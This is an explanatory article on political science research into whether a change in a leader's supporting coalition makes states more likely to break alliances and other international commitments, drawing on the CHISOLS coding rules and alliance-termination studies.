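# Changes in leaders' supporting coalitions and the reliability of international commitments

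## Why changes of leader worry treaty partners

The reliability of an international commitment is the likelihood that a state will keep doing what it promised other states. Commitments range from treaties, which bind a state in international law, to political commitments such as summit declarations, which do not. When the leader who made a commitment leaves office, other governments have to judge whether the successor will keep it. Some quantitative research in political science suggests that this depends less on the change of leader than on whether the new leader relies on support from different groups at home.

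The best-known result of that research comes from Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009). *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* found that changes in leaders' supporting coalitions were associated with the early end of military alliances in nondemocracies but had no effect in democracies. An argument that a new American president with different voters behind him will drop what his predecessor promised therefore needs other evidence.

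It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a change of leader explains a country's refusal to join an agreement. In February 2025 France and India hosted a summit on artificial intelligence in Paris. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that China signed the joint declaration but the United States and Britain did not. Both had signed the declaration of the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, under earlier leaders. The obvious explanation for the American refusal is that a new president had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, but Britain also refused, under a government that had held office since July 2024. The two refused "apparently for contrary reasons", in the words of the Law Gazette, since the British government found the text too vague on governance and national security, while the American vice president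 had come to warn against too much regulation.

### Costs now, benefits later

Other governments care about a successor's intentions because cooperation usually requires investment before it brings any benefit. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about her research, gives some examples: a state shifts its production towards different goods for a trade deal, trains its troops alongside foreign forces, or perhaps buys different weapons. The state would not otherwise have made these changes, and they are worthwhile only if the benefits last long enough to make up for the initial investment.

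Suppose a state must spend 10 units now to gain 2 units in every year that an arrangement survives. If the arrangement has a one-in-ten chance each year of collapsing before it pays out, the expected gains add up to 18 units, well above the 10 spent. If the chance is one in five, they add up to only 8, and the state would do better to stay out, even though the only change is that its partner is less likely to keep to the arrangement. Doubt can therefore do damage before anyone breaks a promise, because a state that expects the arrangement to fail will put less into it from the start.

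Alliances also impose burdens for as long as they last. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, distinguish the continuing burdens of an alliance, such as joint planning and lost freedom of action, from the risk of having to either fight a war for an ally or abandon it when it needs help. A government that accepts such a risk wants to know that its ally would still help if the positions were reversed.

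Threats also depend on policies lasting. Mattes gives the example of sanctions on a country such as Myanmar over human rights violations. The target has little reason to change its conduct if it expects the sanctions to end when the leader who imposed them leaves office. Mattes accepts that some events call for new policies, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did almost everywhere in Europe. She is concerned about changes that no such event justifies, and a change in a leader's domestic backing is one possible source of them.

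### Whose support a leader needs

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is just enough to keep the leader in power. In a modern mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how large a winning coalition has to be. In an autocracy, the selectorate may be the holders of military rank or the members of a ruling party, and the winning coalition is often a handful of powerful people.

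The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader spends public money. In an example from the same authors, a leader can spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country, or divide the money among her supporters. If she needs only 10 supporters, she can give each of them up to $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, each can get at most $10, so they would rather have the public good.

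In that model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that all members of the selectorate have the same tastes for public and private goods, so coalitions differ in size but hardly at all in what their members want from policy. This simplification matters here because research on international commitments has to account for differences in what coalitions want. Exporters and the firms that compete with imports do not want the same trade agreement, so a leader who answers to one group has reasons to keep a promise that a leader who answers to the other would like to drop.

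A leader's supporting coalition consists of the groups in society whose support lets the leader take and keep power. The term focuses on who these groups are rather than on how many people a leader needs, which is the focus of "winning coalition." The datasets call the supporting coalition the source of leader support, or SOLS. *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, a catalogue entry of the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute in Gothenburg, defines a coalition change as a case where the groups whose support allows a leader to hold and exercise power differ from those that the predecessor relied on. When a new leader relies on essentially the same groups, the event is a same-coalition turnover.

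A new leader may keep the predecessor's supporters or rely on different ones. When Gordon Brown succeeded Tony Blair as British prime minister in 2007, Labour stayed in power with the same voters behind it. When David Cameron succeeded Brown in 2010, the Conservatives took office with the support of different voters. Successions in autocracies vary in the same way, since a son may inherit his father's generals, or a rival officer may remove them and install his own. Foreign ministries notice a new leader in all four cases, but the interests behind the government change only with Cameron and the rival officer.

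The distinction also complicates the Paris case. Labour's victory in July 2024 was a change of party, so Britain, like the United States, had different groups in power than in 2023. The two countries differed in February 2025 in how recently the change had happened.

### The ways a commitment can fail

"Breaking a promise" can mean several things, and researchers count only some of them. The largest body of evidence concerns military alliances. Leeds and Savun recorded when and how each alliance ended in a sample of 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. The table lists six ways a commitment can fail alongside their categories.

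| Way of failing | What happens | Treatment by Leeds and Savun |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The commitment reaches its scheduled end, often with its purpose achieved | Fulfilment |
| Refusal to renew | A state waits for the term to run out and declines to extend it | Also fulfilment |
| Breach when called upon | The promised occasion, usually a war, arrives and the state does not act | Violation, if it concerns a major provision and the members do not carry on regardless |
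| Premature termination | A state abandons the commitment before its scheduled end, or the members agree on different main duties | Violation or renegotiation |
| Lawful withdrawal | A state leaves by a route that the agreement itself provides | No category of its own |
| Quiet neglect | The commitment stays on paper and a state stops acting on it | Usually still in force |

Most statistical studies of alliances and coalition change measure premature termination, which is common. Of the 304 alliances, 180 (59 percent) ended prematurely, 105 through violation and 75 through renegotiation. Another 47 ended in fulfilment, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence, as Britain's alliance with Poland did when Germany invaded in 1939. The remaining 44 were still in force at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by new alliances with the same main duties.

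The 59 percent includes 75 renegotiated cases in which both governments agreed to the new terms, so it is not a rate of betrayal. Even in those cases, one government may have agreed only because the other was threatening to leave. Leeds and Savun deliberately counted renegotiation and betrayal together because they saw each as an active decision to change policy.

A separate literature studies whether states break their alliance commitments when called upon to honour them. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states honoured them in war about 75 percent of the time. This figure measures something different from the 59 percent because it covers only alliances tested by war, and many alliances end without facing one.

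The figures miss much of what a new leader can do in the cases covered by the table's remaining rows. If a president dislikes an inherited pact with two years left to run and denounces it at once, the data record a violation. If he waits and lets it lapse, it counts as fulfilled, just like a pact that has served its purpose. Lawful withdrawal raises a different problem. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. It broke no rule, but for a partner that had counted on the treaty, the practical result was much the same as a breach. Leeds and Savun classify an abrogation before the scheduled end as a violation and do not separate out the states that withdrew under a treaty's own terms.

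Neglect is the hardest form of disengagement to detect. To decide whether an alliance was still in effect, the researchers who compiled the data relied first on the governments' official positions. Kenya had a defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part in the 1977–78 war between Somalia and Ethiopia. The two governments reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so it counts as continuing. Where governments had stated no position, the researchers looked for a passed expiry date, a clear violation, a break in diplomatic relations or a new agreement that replaced or contradicted the old one. If they found none of these, they treated the alliance as still in effect. The data therefore do not capture cases where a leader keeps an alliance in name but lets it lapse in practice. The finding of "no effect" in democracies applies only to the formal end of alliances, and elected leaders may have quieter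 ways of disengaging.

The refusals in Paris do not exactly match any row of the table. Neither government broke or left an agreement by declining to sign a new statement, and the closest match is a refusal to renew. The alliance data contain nothing comparable. About three quarters of the agreements in the sample were formally ratified treaties, and even the less formal ones, such as exchanges of diplomatic notes, were written promises about what to do in a war or a military crisis.

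### The dispute over democracies

People debated whether democracies keep their promises long before anyone had data on leaders' supporting coalitions. Thucydides reports that the oligarchs who overthrew the Athenian democracy in 411 BC told the Spartan king Agis that he might prefer to make peace with them, now that he no longer had to deal with the "inconstant commons". Machiavelli argued the opposite, that republics keep their agreements far better than princes do. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, starts from these two passages and restates the oligarchs' point in modern terms, arguing that because voters change their minds, their leaders should find it hard to sustain a commitment.

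Gaubatz agreed with Machiavelli. He argued that the values and institutions of liberal democracies should make their commitments more durable. Military alliances between democracies have in fact lasted longer than others.

Duration, however, is weak evidence of reliability. An alliance formed for one campaign and dissolved on schedule is short but reliable, and one that has lasted for decades may still collapse when a member needs it. In Leeds and Savun's sample, fulfilled alliances had the shortest average life of any group. They also examined violations directly, and the risk that an alliance would end in violation was 55 percent lower when its members were democracies. Leeds likewise found nondemocracies more likely to violate their commitments in war. The evidence on pairs of democracies is thin, though, because only 7 percent of the 304 alliances, or about 21, joined two democracies.

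Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) argued instead, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, that changes in the governing majority can weaken a democracy's commitments. By the time an ally asks for help, the majority that made the promise may have been replaced by one that never wanted it. On this account, the regular changes of government that make leaders accountable to their own citizens also make them less dependable partners for other states.

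Gaubatz stresses what keeps a democratic government's policy stable, and Gartzke and Gleditsch stress what changes it, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Both treat democracy as the cause. But comparing democracies with other states groups Japan, where one party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, with Britain, where Labour and the Conservatives alternated in power. It also groups a dictator who relies on his father's generals with one who has just replaced them. Rotation in office can unsettle a commitment only if the incoming majority wants something different from the outgoing one, and neither side of the dispute establishes when that is so.

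Leeds and Savun come closer, since they look at change inside a country over the life of an alliance. They found that the risk of premature termination was 53 percent higher once a member's domestic institutions had changed. But they defined institutional change as a movement of at least two points on standard scales of democracy and autocracy. Those scores stay the same when an ordinary election hands power from one party to its rival, or when a palace coup swaps one set of backers for another under the same kind of regime. To find out whether a leader with different backers puts existing commitments at risk, researchers first had to record which groups each leader depended on.

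## What counts as a change in a leader's supporting coalition

The main record of such changes is the Change in Source of Leader Support (CHISOLS) dataset. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) introduced it in *Measuring change in source of leader support* so that researchers could compare the effects of new leaders, new interests behind the leader and new political institutions. The first release covered 169 countries and 2,412 leaders from 1919 to 2008, according to McCaig in *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition*. Version 5.0 runs to 2018 and includes every country with more than 500,000 people.

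Some earlier researchers used regime change as a proxy for a change of ruling group. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018), a study of how hostile relationships between states end, objected that one often happens without the other. Mattes and colleagues likewise found that coalition changes often happen without a coup or any large institutional change, even in nondemocracies.

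### From a new leader to a new coalition

Coders first identify who governs each country. CHISOLS takes most of its leaders from Archigos, a database that lists the "effective primary ruler" of each independent state, as QoG's *Number of leader transitions in the year* explains. In Britain this is the prime minister, so Elizabeth II's accession in 1952 does not count as a change of leader. Each transition is dated to the day the new leader takes power, so if a president leaves in December and the successor takes power in January, the change is recorded in January.

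The coders then ask whether the new leader relies on different groups, without considering what the leader does in office. Researchers use the dataset to test whether a different supporting coalition leads to different policies, and the test would be circular if coders inferred the coalition from the policies. When Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Canada in March 2025, he quickly ended the consumer carbon tax that Trudeau had defended for years. If coders took this as evidence that Carney relied on different groups, researchers could not use the case to test whether a change in coalition leads to a change in policy.

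Coders rely instead on facts they can establish without looking at policy, such as the new leader's party or whether a ruling junta is still in place. The relevant facts depend on the kind of regime. CHISOLS ends in 2018. For the examples in the table and the cases discussed after it, the author applied the rules rather than copying entries from the dataset.

| Kind of regime | When a new leader is a coalition change | Example |
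|---|---|---|
| Democracy | The new leader comes from a different party | France, 1981: the Socialist Mitterrand defeats Giscard d'Estaing (change) |
| Single-party regime | The party's rule has ended | Mexico, 1976: one president from the ruling party follows another (no change) |
| Military regime | The military regime has ended | Brazil, 1974: General Geisel follows General Médici (no change) |
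| Personalist regime | The old ruler had not designated the successor | Haiti, 1971: François Duvalier's chosen heir, his son, takes over (no change) |
| Monarchy | The throne has passed to another dynasty | Saudi Arabia, 1982: Fahd succeeds his half-brother Khalid (no change) |

The rules for autocracies rest on a guess about who holds power. A ruling party or an officer corps can outlast any one leader, so a successor from inside it probably depends on the same supporters. A personalist dictator's followers owe their positions to him. They have a good chance of keeping them if his chosen heir takes over, but may well lose them if someone else does.

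Independents in democracies need special rules because they have no party to compare. Mario Monti, the economist who replaced Silvio Berlusconi as Italy's prime minister in 2011, governed with votes from both Berlusconi's party and its opponents. Nobody could work out whose support he needed just by knowing that he had no party.

Some autocracies fit more than one row. The variable list in QoG's *Change in Source of Leader Support* includes hybrids such as military-personalist regimes, along with oligarchies and countries under warlords. If a general who has ruled in his own name dies and his fellow officers choose a replacement he never designated, the coalition has changed under the personalist rule but not under the military rule. Coders have to decide which element of the regime matters more before they can code such a case.

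The main variable counts a coalition change only if the new coalition held power for more than 30 days in a row, so it excludes a junta that falls after three weeks. It also excludes a separate category of "minor" changes, according to QoG.

For the years 1946 to 2008, coders agreed with one another in 93.4 percent of the state-years (one country in one year) that contained a change of leader. If they had guessed at random, at the rates of change found in the data, they would have agreed only a little more than half the time. The rules are therefore clear enough for different people to apply them in the same way. But the rules could still be wrong, because agreeing on a prime minister's party is much easier than knowing whether the party label captures whose support she needs.

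In the same period, 61 percent of the democratic state-years with a new leader contained a coalition change, compared with 45 percent of the nondemocratic ones. By this count, a study that treated every new leader as a sign of new interests would be wrong in about two out of five democratic cases and more than half of the others. The higher democratic figure fits Gartzke and Gleditsch's premise that governing majorities come and go, but it does not show whether commitments become less reliable when they do.

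### Five hard cases

The change from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025 counts as a coalition change because a Republican replaced a Democrat. It is less clear how much their supporters differed. In 2023 Mattes noted that Biden had kept much of Trump's trade policy, which she attributed partly to their competition for the same blue-collar workers. On trade at least, the two presidents may have had to please some of the same people.

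CHISOLS also compares each leader only with the immediate predecessor. Under its rules, the United States had coalition changes in 2017, 2021 and 2025, although the 2025 change brought back a president whose supporters had been in power before. Trump negotiated the USMCA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, in his first term. A researcher using CHISOLS to study the agreement's survival would treat 2021 and 2025 as the same kind of event, even though only the 2021 change replaced the coalition that had made the agreement.

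Canada's change from Trudeau to Carney was a same-coalition turnover, since both men led the Liberal Party. But after the April 2025 election, Carney's government seems to have rested on a noticeably different set of voters from Trudeau's. The Liberals won almost 44 percent of the vote, up from about a third in 2021, while the left-wing New Democrats fell from about 18 percent to about 6. Carney was already prime minister when the new voters turned to him, so there was no change of leader to code.

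In Germany, the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz replaced the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz in May 2025. Under the party rule, this counts as a coalition change. Yet the Social Democrats stayed in government as Merz's junior partner, and Boris Pistorius kept his job as defence minister.

Mattes, one of the dataset's creators, has discussed the reverse case, in which Scholz succeeded Angela Merkel in 2021. The chancellor's party changed, so this is also a coalition change under the rule. But Mattes said that she and Leeds would not have expected much change in foreign policy, because the Social Democrats had been part of Merkel's government and the two chancellors' sources of support overlapped. The yes-or-no coding leaves out this information. By the same reasoning, Merz's arrival is a mild case, however it is coded.

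Japan's most recent case is harder to classify. In October 2025 Sanae Takaichi replaced Shigeru Ishiba as prime minister. Both belonged to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), so under the rule this counts as a same-coalition turnover. Days earlier, however, the smaller party Komeito had ended its 26-year partnership with the LDP. The Osaka-based Japan Innovation Party took Komeito's place and agreed to support Takaichi without joining her cabinet.

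Komeito's strength comes from Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist movement whose members had also turned out for LDP candidates in many districts, so the LDP had just lost part of its supporting coalition. The German and Japanese codings therefore seem reversed. A change is coded for Germany, where a large party stayed in government, but not for Japan, where an important partner left.

The last case is Iran in 2005, when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, succeeded the reformist Mohammad Khatami as president. Ali Khamenei remained Supreme Leader, with command of the armed forces and the final word on foreign policy. If he was the effective ruler, Iran's leader did not change.

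If the president counts as leader, the coding depends on how the regime is classified. Ahmadinejad drew support from different voters and factions than Khatami did, so a coder who treated Iran as a democracy would record a change. But candidates needed a clerical council's approval to stand, and the clerical regime survived the election. The rule for single-party regimes seems the closest fit, and under that rule there was no change. Iran is therefore best coded as having no coalition change, whoever counts as its leader.

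The timing of Iran's nuclear decisions supports this. On 1 August 2005, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it would resume converting uranium, work it had suspended under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany. Khatami was still president, so the announcement that broke the suspension came before Ahmadinejad took office.

### What a yes-or-no measure leaves out

CHISOLS records whether the coalition changed, but not by how much or in which direction. A government that replaces all its predecessor's supporters gets the same code as one that keeps half of them. Moves from left to right and from right to left also share a code. Mattes and colleagues suggest combining CHISOLS with other datasets, including one that places governments on a left–right scale. This would help identify the direction of a change, but it would help less with commitments that do not divide left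 and right neatly.

Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Behind the Throne*. They call CHISOLS excellent but point out that it relies on proxies, such as the party composition of governments and the presence of a military regime, and does not directly record who belongs to a coalition. A user can learn that Brazil's coalition changed in a given year, but not whether landowners left it or trade unions joined. A good test of the theory would require data on which groups had gained or lost power.

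Coalitions also change while a leader stays in office. Knutsen and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who at first relied on most of Iraq's Sunni tribes and later mainly on people from his home town, Tikrit. CHISOLS compares leaders with their predecessors, so it cannot record this kind of shift. Carney gained new voters in April 2025, a milder example from a democracy. A party can even replace much of its electorate over a few decades while its successive leaders keep the same label.

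Knutsen and colleagues built their own dataset, which does name the groups. About 1,000 country experts chose from 14 categories, such as the military, business elites and the urban working classes, to describe who supported roughly 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. Even if the dataset covered the cases from 2025, it would not settle them. For a democracy, the experts had to say who upheld the democratic system as a whole and disregard who supported the government of the day, so an ordinary election would not necessarily change their answer.

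The experts also disagreed about some autocracies. Three in four thought the army belonged to the coalition behind Mobutu's regime in Zaire in 1980, and they split evenly over Saudi Arabia in 1997. Party labels are crude evidence, but coders can identify them without guessing.

Coding errors matter for any study that finds a weak effect or none, because they can make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that a coalition change raises the yearly risk that an agreement ends from 4 percent to 8 percent, but a fifth of the years coded as having a change had none, and a fifth of the years coded as having no change had one. The measured risk would be 7.2 percent in years coded as having a change and 4.8 percent in the others, so a true difference of 4 percentage points would appear as 2.4. If party labels are a worse guide to coalitions in democracies than regime survival is in autocracies, part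 of any difference in results between democracies and autocracies could come from the measure. Nobody has shown that party labels are worse, and the rules for autocracies also miss some changes.

### A rival measure: who lost power, and to whom

Amanda Licht, a political scientist, coded many of the same successions for a different purpose, which was to test whether economic sanctions bring down the leaders they target. *Hazards or Hassles* (Licht 2017) found a considerably more modest effect than earlier studies had. Licht had to separate leaders who lost their supporters from leaders who left for other reasons, such as a term limit, and she explained her method in an online appendix (2014).

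Licht first classified incoming leaders by their relationship to the outgoing leader. An heir is typically a member of the same party or faction, a protégé or a relative, with no sign of a rift in news reports. A challenger comes from another party or a rival faction, or takes power by force. Some successors, such as the heads of caretaker governments, are neutral. When a leader resigned, she also checked the news for "severe political pressure", meaning popular unrest, discontent inside the government or junta, or fear of a coup. She recorded a "winning coalition failure" if the leader fell by irregular means, resigned under such pressure or was replaced by a challenger.

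Of the 928 exits she compared with Archigos, 641 were failures by this standard, including 441 of the 672 that Archigos classes as regular. In her full sample, she counted 20 of the 222 successions by heirs as failures because the outgoing leader had resigned under pressure.

Margaret Thatcher's fall is one of the 20. Licht coded it as a failure because Thatcher's own colleagues had turned against her, but CHISOLS's party rule gives no coalition change because John Major, who succeeded her in 1990, was also a Conservative. The two measures differ in the same way on the 1993 change from Brian Mulroney to Kim Campbell in Canada. They would probably also differ on Trudeau and Ishiba, who both resigned under pressure from members of their own parties.

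In Thatcher's case, CHISOLS is more useful to another government wondering whether Britain will keep a promise, because Major needed broadly the same party and voters even though she had lost power. Licht's measure is better for autocracies. Licht points out that CHISOLS codes a military regime only by whether the junta remains in place, while she coded whether a rival or an heir within it had taken over. A general who ousts another and promotes his own allies may well depend on different officers, but CHISOLS records no change as long as the military regime lasts. Licht extends this criticism to autocracies in general, which goes too far, since CHISOLS does record a coalition change when an undesignated successor replaces a personalist ruler.

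Her approach also leads to a different result for Iran. She also started from Archigos, and her list shows Khatami succeeding Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani in 1997, so it treats the president as the leader. She coded Khatami as an heir. Her list ends in 2004, but Ahmadinejad came from a rival faction and would count as a challenger under her criteria, so Khatami's coalition would count as having failed in 2005.

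Licht's coding requires more judgement, and some of its entries are puzzling. It lists Gro Harlem Brundtland of the Norwegian Labour Party as the political heir of the Conservative Kåre Willoch in 1986, although Licht's criteria would class a leader from a different party as a challenger. Under its party rule, CHISOLS records a coalition change, which is surely right.

At least one important case counts as a change under neither approach. Deng Xiaoping pushed Hua Guofeng aside in China around 1980 and led the country towards market reform. But Licht lists Deng as Hua's heir, and CHISOLS's rule for single-party regimes allows no coalition change while the Communist Party rules. A statistical study using either coding would therefore treat the interests behind the Chinese government as unchanged in the year Deng rose to power.

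## Broken alliances and coalition change

Leeds and colleagues collected their own data on coalition changes to test whether a new coalition makes a government more likely to abandon its promises to treaty partners. In military alliances with two members between 1919 and 2001, they found an association between coalition changes and premature termination in nondemocracies, but no effect in democracies.

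The article's abstract gives the direction of these results but not their size, which matters a good deal to an ally. If 5 percent of alliances normally end early in a given year, a coalition change that raises the risk to 6 percent is hardly worth preparing for, but one that raises it to 20 percent is. The abstract also leaves out the number of alliances, the unit of analysis, the statistical model and the control variables.

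### Measuring the risk of an early end

In an earlier study of premature termination, Leeds and Savun count an alliance as renegotiated only if its main duties change, meaning what the members must do in a military conflict and when. The old alliance has ended early if two governments replace a promise to defend each other with a promise to consult, but it continues if they only set up a new joint committee.

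In the data, a revolution or change of leader does not end an alliance unless the new government explicitly announces a new policy. Russia's alliances count as ended in 1917 because the Soviet government renounced them all, while the Soviet Union's count as continuing after 1991 because Russia committed to keeping its agreements. Without this rule, domestic upheaval would end alliances by definition, so no one could test whether upheaval makes alliances more likely to end.

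Leeds and Savun analyzed 3,878 alliance-years from 289 alliances, counting each year of an alliance as a separate observation. For each year, they recorded whether conditions had changed since the two governments signed, for example whether either member's share of world power had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent.

They then estimated a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the risk that an alliance ends at a given age if it has lasted until then. The model makes no assumption about how this risk rises or falls as alliances get older, and estimates how much each condition multiplies it:

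h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t, each x is a condition, such as a change in political institutions, and each b is its estimated coefficient. The coefficient for institutional change was 0.428, and exp(0.428) is about 1.53, which gives the 53 percent increase in risk.

Violation and renegotiation may have different causes, so Leeds and Savun also modelled them separately. In the violation model, an alliance that ended in any other way left the sample at that point. The last two columns of the table convert their coefficients into percentages.

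| Change | Premature termination | Violation only | Renegotiation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member's share of world power moves by more than 10% | +88% | +154% | No detectable effect |
| Either member's political institutions change | +53% | +76% | No detectable effect |
| The outside threat to either member falls by more than 30% | +62% | No detectable effect | +67% (weak evidence) |
| Either member forms a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |

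Leeds and Savun warn that the 226 percent figure is probably misleading, because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one. The result for outside threat is statistically significant only when the threshold is 30 percent.

The risk of violation was 62 percent lower when an alliance agreement also covered non-military matters, such as trade, and 59 percent lower when it joined a major power to a minor one. The 55 percent reduction for democracies applies to each of the two members that is democratic, so an alliance between two democracies would have a risk about 79 percent lower than one between two nondemocracies.

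Each step up a three-level scale of peacetime military coordination roughly doubled the risk of violation, although the researchers had expected joint commands and bases to hold allies together. They had no clear explanation, but suggested that some ambitious agreements collapse in disputes over how to carry them out. Syria and Libya agreed in 1980 to integrate their armed forces completely, and the plan soon failed.

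In *Terminating Alliances*, the published version of this research, Leeds and Savun ask whether states keep agreements only while circumstances stay the same or in good faith even when they change. They find that governments do leave alliances that have lost their value, but some kinds of government do so less readily, and some kinds of agreement are harder to leave.

### Keeping promises in war

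Research on whether allies help each other in war also points to changes since the alliance was signed. An earlier estimate suggested that states could expect their allies to join them in war only about 25 percent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) examined what each treaty required and found that allies met their obligations 74.5 percent of the time. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight. A state that promises to stay neutral and does so has kept its word, but it looks unreliable if researchers count only who joined the war.

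States broke about a quarter of their commitments. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds reasons that alliances impose burdens, so governments mostly sign ones they expect to honour. When they break one, she argues, either doing so had few consequences for them or something had changed since the signing. She found that changes in a state's power or in the way it makes policy strongly predicted broken commitments. Major powers were also more likely to break theirs.

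### What "no effect" means

A finding of no effect usually means that researchers could not distinguish an effect from chance, either because there is none or because they had too little data to detect it. Harrison's (2013) master's thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, illustrates this problem. It covers 136 cases between 1816 and 1991 in which a state had invoked an alliance. Splitting the cases that involved several allies into pairs gave 284 cases of one state calling on another, and the state called on broke its promise in 79 of them (28 percent).

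Harrison found no significant difference between democracies and other states, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out Leeds's finding that nondemocracies are more likely to break their word. Only about 55 of the 284 cases involved a call on a democracy, and Harrison's model gives democracy a coefficient of 0.056 with a standard error of 0.221. If nondemocracies break 28 percent of their promises, the 95 percent confidence interval for democracies runs from about 17 percent to about 46 percent. The result is therefore consistent with democracies being far more reliable than other states or far less. The true uncertainty may be larger still, because several allies' responses to the same war are not independent.

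The alliance result for democracies could have a similar weakness, because early endings that follow a coalition change in a democracy are probably rare. In Leeds and Savun's sample, which overlaps with the later one, only about 36 percent of alliances had a democratic member, and those alliances were less likely to end in violation.

Suppose the data contain 200 alliance-years in which a democracy has just had a coalition change, and the normal risk of an early end is 3 percent a year. We would expect about 6 alliances to end early if coalition change makes no difference, and 9 if it raises the risk by half, about as much as institutional change did in Leeds and Savun's study. But when the expected number is 6, chance alone can easily produce anything from 2 to 11, so a researcher would usually miss the effect. With 2,000 alliance-years, the expected numbers would be 60 and 90, and the researcher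 would rarely miss it.

It can also be hard to tell which ally was responsible for an alliance's end. Leeds and Savun treat each alliance as a single unit, partly because former allies tend to blame each other for its failure. In their sample, about four in five alliances with a democratic member also had a nondemocratic one. If an alliance between Britain and a dictatorship ends the year after a British election, the dictator may have been the one who wanted to leave. Such cases would make any effect of elections harder to detect.

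To show that democratic institutions weaken the effect of coalition change, a researcher has to test the difference between the estimates for democracies and nondemocracies directly. A clear effect in nondemocracies and an unclear one in democracies would not prove that the two groups differ. For example, coalition change might raise the risk of a broken alliance by an estimated 60 percent in nondemocracies, with a plausible range from 8 to 137 percent, and by 30 percent in democracies, with a range from a 30 percent fall to a 140 percent rise. Only the first estimate would be statistically significant, but the second range would contain all of the first.

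The result for democracies is therefore best described as no detectable effect. A very large effect would probably have shown up, so the result is evidence against the idea that elections routinely destroy alliances, but a modest effect is still possible.

### Which alliances get signed, and which survive

The sample also contains only alliances that governments chose to sign. Suppose a democracy's leaders consider ten alliances. Both main parties want six of them, and only the party in office wants the other four. If the leaders expect trouble getting the four through the legislature, they may sign only the six. When the opposition wins the next election, it keeps all six, and a researcher finds that coalition change had no effect. If the leaders had signed all ten, the new government might have dropped the other four.

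*Careful Commitments*, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, gives some reason to think that democracies do select in this way, because it links democracy to more cautious choices about what to promise in an alliance. If so, the alliance result is good evidence about promises that democracies made carefully, but much weaker evidence about a promise that one leader made quickly and without the opposition's support.

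Leeds and Savun faced a similar problem with the terms of alliances. Friendly states may be more likely to add trade provisions to a military pact, and their friendship could be what keeps the pact in force. Leeds and Savun replied that leaders choose such provisions because they expect them to work, but accepted that their research design could not separate the effect of the provisions from that of whatever led governments to choose them.

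The alliances that survive coalition changes are also a selected group. An alliance that has outlasted two changes of party is probably acceptable to both parties, so a third change should have little effect. In democracies where parties alternate in power, alliances go through these changes early and often. A dictatorship may go thirty years without a coalition change, and then all its alliances go through their first one at the same time. This difference in timing could explain part of the gap between democracies and nondemocracies. The Cox model helps by comparing alliances of the same age, but these may have been through very different numbers of coalition changes.

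### Coups, revolutions and lost patrons

In nondemocracies, the main difficulty is that coalition changes often coincide with other upheavals. Iran's 1979 revolution removed the Shah's supporters from power, and that November the new government cancelled Iran's 1959 defence agreement with the United States. But the revolution also abolished the monarchy and brought in a new constitution, so the case cannot show whether the agreement ended because different groups were in charge or because the system of government had changed.

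This problem rarely arises in democracies. Leeds and Savun note that almost all states that were democracies when they entered an alliance stayed democratic while it lasted. Coalition changes in democracies therefore usually result from ordinary elections under unchanged rules, so a simple comparison of democracies with non-democracies partly compares the effects of elections with those of revolutions.

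*A certain gamble* (2023), an article on how rivalries between states end, makes this objection to research on leaders and coalitions more generally. It argues that earlier studies often confused a change of leader or winning coalition with deeper reform of a country's institutions, and that only institutional reform should end a rivalry. The objection is also serious for the alliance result, though a government might need deeper change to convince a rival than to abandon an ally.

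Some coalition changes in nondemocracies leave institutions intact. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura found many such cases when they built the CHISOLS dataset, and researchers can use them to see whether alliances still end early. If they do, institutional upheaval cannot fully explain why alliances end early after coalition changes.

That comparison would still not account for events abroad that both bring down a government and end its alliances. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the Soviet Union would no longer use force to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power. Most of them fell within months, and their alliances with Moscow ended soon after. The new leaders relied on different groups, and many wanted independence from Moscow. But the alliances had also lost the Soviet power that held them together, and they might not have lasted long even under the old leaders.

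A government can also abandon an alliance without any change at home. Anwar Sadat signed Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 and cancelled it in 1976, after his strategy had shifted towards the United States. A study of coalition change can estimate how much a new coalition adds to the risk of a broken alliance, but an ally that watches only for new coalitions will miss cases like this one.

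### Beyond formal alliances

The alliance findings mostly concern ratified treaties, and it is unclear whether they also apply to weaker promises. Leeds and Savun detected no difference between ratified treaties and less formal agreements in the risk of being abandoned, but the 95 percent confidence interval around their estimate is wide, running from a risk 57 percent lower for ratified treaties to one 48 percent higher.

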